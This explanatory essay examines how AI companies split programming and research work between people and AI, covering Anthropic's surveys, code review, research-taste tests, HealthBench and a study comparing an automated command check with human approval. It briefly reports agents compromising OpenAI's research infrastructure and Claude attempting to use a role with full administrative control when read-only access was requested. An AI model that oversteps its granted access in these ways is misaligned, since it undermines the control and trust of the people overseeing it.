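Companies that build AI also use it for their own programming and research, so their staff get each new model early and can change who checks which work within months. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the most detail. Outsiders can't check most of the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all three companies sell the products they describe. But their accounts record what the people closest to these systems thought a machine couldn't do, and how soon they changed their minds.

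### What engineers kept in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it.

They used Claude for tasks whose results they could check quickly, code they would soon throw away, and work that bored them. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. They did high-level planning themselves, and also made the design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organization.

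Some of these reasons have little to do with what Claude could do. An engineer who keeps the enjoyable work is making a reasonable choice, but isn't claiming that only a human can do it. Another engineer had a better reason for keeping a task. The engineer knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude did not know by default, and explaining it all would have taken longer than doing the task. This knowledge wasn't written down, but a team can write down this kind of information once and give it to the model every time.

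Anthropic's engineers described the line between their work and Claude's as a "moving target". Records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, show that staff were already giving Claude some of the work they said they kept. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of their use of Claude Code in February 2025 to 9.9% in August. These are shares of use, so they don't show how much design people still did by themselves.

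The survey was not anonymous, and keen users may have been more willing to answer it. Both would tend to exaggerate how much people delegated. This makes it more believable that people were keeping design work for themselves, since employees of an AI company had no obvious reason to understate what its product could do.

Several engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some staff occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice.

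### From reviewing everything to reviewing some of it

Ten months after the survey, the team that builds Claude Code no longer had people review every change. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, sums up the old rule as "Humans review everything". Under the new rule, Claude checks style, finds and fixes bugs, and adds tests, while people review the parts where their expertise matters. Fung wants a lawyer to consider how much legal risk to take, security experts to read sensitive code, and product managers and designers to contribute product sense and taste.

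Of these, the security review is the most clearly a prediction, since the reviewer judges whether somebody could break in. The lawyer helps decide how much risk the company will accept, and the designer partly decides what the product should be like. Better models will therefore probably take over the security review first, and they are already very good at part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. A security expert may still know which parts of a particular system matter most. Fung expects the need for people to change again with the next model.

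The amount of code was part of the reason for the new rule. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of a reviewer's workload, because a reviewer working the same hours would have an eighth of the time for each line.

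Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, so the team may have stopped reviewing every piece of work because it could no longer keep up, rather than because it had found the reviews didn't help.

There is some evidence that Claude's code reviews catch bugs that engineers miss. Anthropic looked back at bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website claude.ai, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. But because the analysis covered only bugs the engineers had missed, it doesn't measure how many other bugs they caught that Claude would have missed. A company needs that number before it drops human review. It could get it by having Claude and an engineer separately review the same sample of changes, then counting the bugs that only one of them found.

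### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's customers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

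The 70% partly reflects how such sessions work. Each session begins with a person's request, which is itself a planning decision, so people would make a good share of these decisions even if Claude were the better planner.

Success rates better show whether people's knowledge helps. The AI model also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. To count, a session had to be rated successful by the model and have firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. The researchers compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value, so the gap is not simply due to experts choosing easier tasks.

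Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. An accountant who has never written code but knows which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert in that task. In centaur chess too, being skilled at the job the machine had taken over did little to help people direct it.

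The link between expertise and success is a correlation, and the ratings of both came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that happened to go well could have made the user look more expert. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and they left out sessions that run without a person taking part, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

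### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides work between people and AI in much the same way. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work.

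Two of OpenAI's measurements relate to how much those people contribute. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning.

Neither measurement shows how much the agents needed people. An intervention that rescues a task about to fail counts the same as one that changes a detail. Planning would be a small share of the text whether people or agents did it, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence and writing the project's code takes thousands of lines.

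A decision at OpenAI in July 2026 is a clearer example of the work people kept for themselves. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. How much progress to give up for safety depends on what the company values, and someone has to be accountable for the choice.

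Human developers at Google reviewed the code that AI generated, which made up 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. When Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, it said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also said that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly.

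The 75% measures who wrote the code and the 88% measures how often a person was needed along the way, so the two figures are compatible. "Steer or contribute" could cover both a developer who adds one sentence of guidance and one who rewrites half the result, so the 88% is a poor measure of how much worse the code would have been without people. It does imply that about one change in eight needed no steering.

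By late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account and the October figures can both be true, since AI can help a great deal while people steer most of the changes. But the two statements would give an outsider very different ideas of how much people still do.

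Schillings, a speaker from Google DeepMind, said at a 2026 conference for programmers that when he reads a function written by Google's model Gemini, he rarely thinks he could do better (AI Engineer, 2026). He still sees a role for people in designing a system's architecture, examining its implications and thinking inductively, which means recognizing patterns in a wider context and deciding what they mean. Inductive reasoning was also in the human column of the 1951 Fitts list, and machine learning has since taken over much of it.

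### Is "research taste" the human part?

Anthropic's staff mentioned "taste" in 2025, and it is still the most common answer to what AI research still needs people for. Anthropic describes research taste and judgment as an area where people have an advantage for now, meaning that they are better at picking problems worth working on, knowing which results to trust and recognizing when to give up on an approach. Picking problems depends partly on what counts as a good outcome. The other two are predictions, so researchers can test whether a machine makes them better than a person does.

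Anthropic tried to do this with real work. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test went as follows:

1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour, following a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment and ask what it would do next.
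3. Have another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

Across 129 such moments, the company's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026, Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time.

The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when it already knew they had chosen badly. Even a much weaker decision-maker could look good on such moments. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like, and mainly uses the researchers' choices as a fixed standard for comparing models, which is a reasonable use of the test. The newer model did better on the same moments, but there were only 129 of them, so chance could move each figure by about 8 points either way.

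A footnote gives a very different result. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole project. If d is the share of steps at which the researcher takes a detour, then

share of steps where the model is better = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

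If 20% of steps are detours, the model's suggestion is better about 29% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if over two-thirds of steps were detours. The estimate is crude because many steps are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% figure covers several models, not just Mythos Preview. But it suggests that in early 2026 a laboratory would have done worse by letting the model choose every step.

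The model's suggestions could still have helped at the detours if somebody had known when a detour was coming. Researchers don't know when they are about to waste an afternoon, so they can't ask for help only then. Raghu and colleagues faced the same sorting problem with photographs of the retina. A model could offer a second opinion at every step, but the researcher would have to recognize which opinions were good.

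Another weakness is that the judge of Claude's work was also Claude. The 20% result is somewhat reassuring, since a judge that always favored Claude would not have sided with people so often. But in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch's main finding is also the best evidence that people still have an advantage in taste. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, and none of the models met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Picking out key findings is close to what Anthropic means by knowing which results to trust. The models were newer than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's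 64% did not mean the gap had closed.

Epoch's tasks come from one organization, and graders may mark down an approach that differs from their own. But another test gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch asked recent models to discover a new way of training AI, then compared their results with a technique from a recent paper the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gave. The test covers only one technique so far.

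Machines have done much better when people fixed the goal in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents proposed and designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

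These results support a narrower claim than "research taste is human". Agents can already choose good experiments when they can track their progress with a score, but they are much weaker at recognizing for themselves that an idea is new or a finding important. Anthropic itself suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks only for a time.

The word "taste" also makes the claim hard to disprove. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers used it for design decisions, some of which they were already starting to hand over. A year later the company used it for choosing problems and interpreting results. If "taste" means whatever people still do better, it will always be human, just as "judgment" in the Fitts report partly meant the work that was left over. A laboratory choosing which decisions to keep for people would do better to list them separately and test each one.

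### Doctors as reviewers and as the standard

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about health. Doctors wrote the criteria for a good answer to each question, and a language model marked the answers against them. OpenAI also had doctors write answers. Some worked from scratch, and others could start from its models' answers and try to improve them.

Doctors improved the answers of models from 2024 but, on average, not those of models from April 2025. By the test's measure, this kind of review went from useful to roughly useless within a year. Anyone who had made doctors' review a permanent requirement after testing it with the earlier models would soon have been relying on an outdated result.

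The doctors never met a patient and had no information beyond the conversation the model saw. Review is least likely to help in that situation. They also don't normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window, and a short, sensible answer can lose marks for leaving things out. A doctor who knows the patient might well have improved the newer answers.

OpenAI still depended on doctors to define a good answer after they could no longer improve the answers themselves. A model can meet criteria written by doctors better than any one of those doctors can, because no single doctor remembers all the criteria every time. A health service in this position would get more from its doctors by having them write and update the criteria than by having them edit each reply.

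### Approving commands

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests for individual subscribers and small teams. To justify the change, the company published a comparison of the automated check with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared on screen in place of one ordinary permission request, though it would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

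Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other allowed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The six commands in the top right are the dangerous ones that people caught and the check allowed. The check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, an increase from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. A good second reviewer would catch what the first tends to miss, but these testers mostly caught commands that the check also blocked.

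They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. One would expect this decline from research on vigilance, because nearly every request is harmless.

If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and a user spent five seconds on each request, someone who performed like the testers would spend about ten hours for each dangerous command caught without the automated check. With the check running as well, each extra catch would take about 240 hours. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the time would still be long if dangerous commands were ten times as common.

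Anthropic built the check that did better, and it has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code. Customers can get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. The company says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. They also didn't know things an owner would, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch less than half as many as the check.

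Real users don't seem much more careful. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let Claude run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Users also approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone proves little, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them.

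Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. It is useful mainly because it involves real projects and its result agrees with the experiment's.

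The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it couldn't measure how often the check blocks a safe one, which is the other side of the break-even formula. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, and some of those blocks were probably unnecessary. But an unnecessary block usually wastes a little time, while a dangerous command might delete a customer's data.

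Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who runs the system may know facts that would lead them to reject a bad command, and reading three requests is less tiring than reading a hundred. But even at the start of a session, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. An organization that follows this advice should make the engineer slow down, perhaps by having them write out what the command will do before approving it.

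### Approving plans

Claude Code also presents plans for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans.

Users probably keep reading the plans Claude asks them to approve, because they are being asked to think about something they care about and the plans often need changing. Users also know things that Claude doesn't, such as what the boss asked for or which feature the team is about to drop. The higher success rate of people who understood their task fits this too, though those figures cover everything a user did in a session, not only the approval of plans.

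But a rejection rate, like a log of overrides, doesn't show whether the rejections were right. Some users may reject a plan that would have worked because they are used to a different method. Others may have changed their minds about what they want, or may reject a good plan to add a detail. The 61% of plans that users approve may also include bad ones they didn't read. Users' rejection of 39% of plans shows that they are doing something when they review them, which can't be said of most permission requests, but that rate alone couldn't justify making plan approval a duty.

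Reviewing plans also can't replace checking commands, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role that would have given full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. A person reviewing the plan would have seen a request for read-only access and rightly approved it.

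The evidence that approving commands is a poor use of people's time is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they should do instead. People added so little to the automated check that almost any other use of their time would be better, but whether reviewing plans is a good use is still a guess. A company could find out by taking a random sample of rejected plans and having Claude carry out the original and revised versions of each in separate copies of the project. Independent engineers could then test which version worked better, without knowing which was which. They could not fully judge which version the user should have preferred, because a user who rejects a plan is partly deciding what the program is for.
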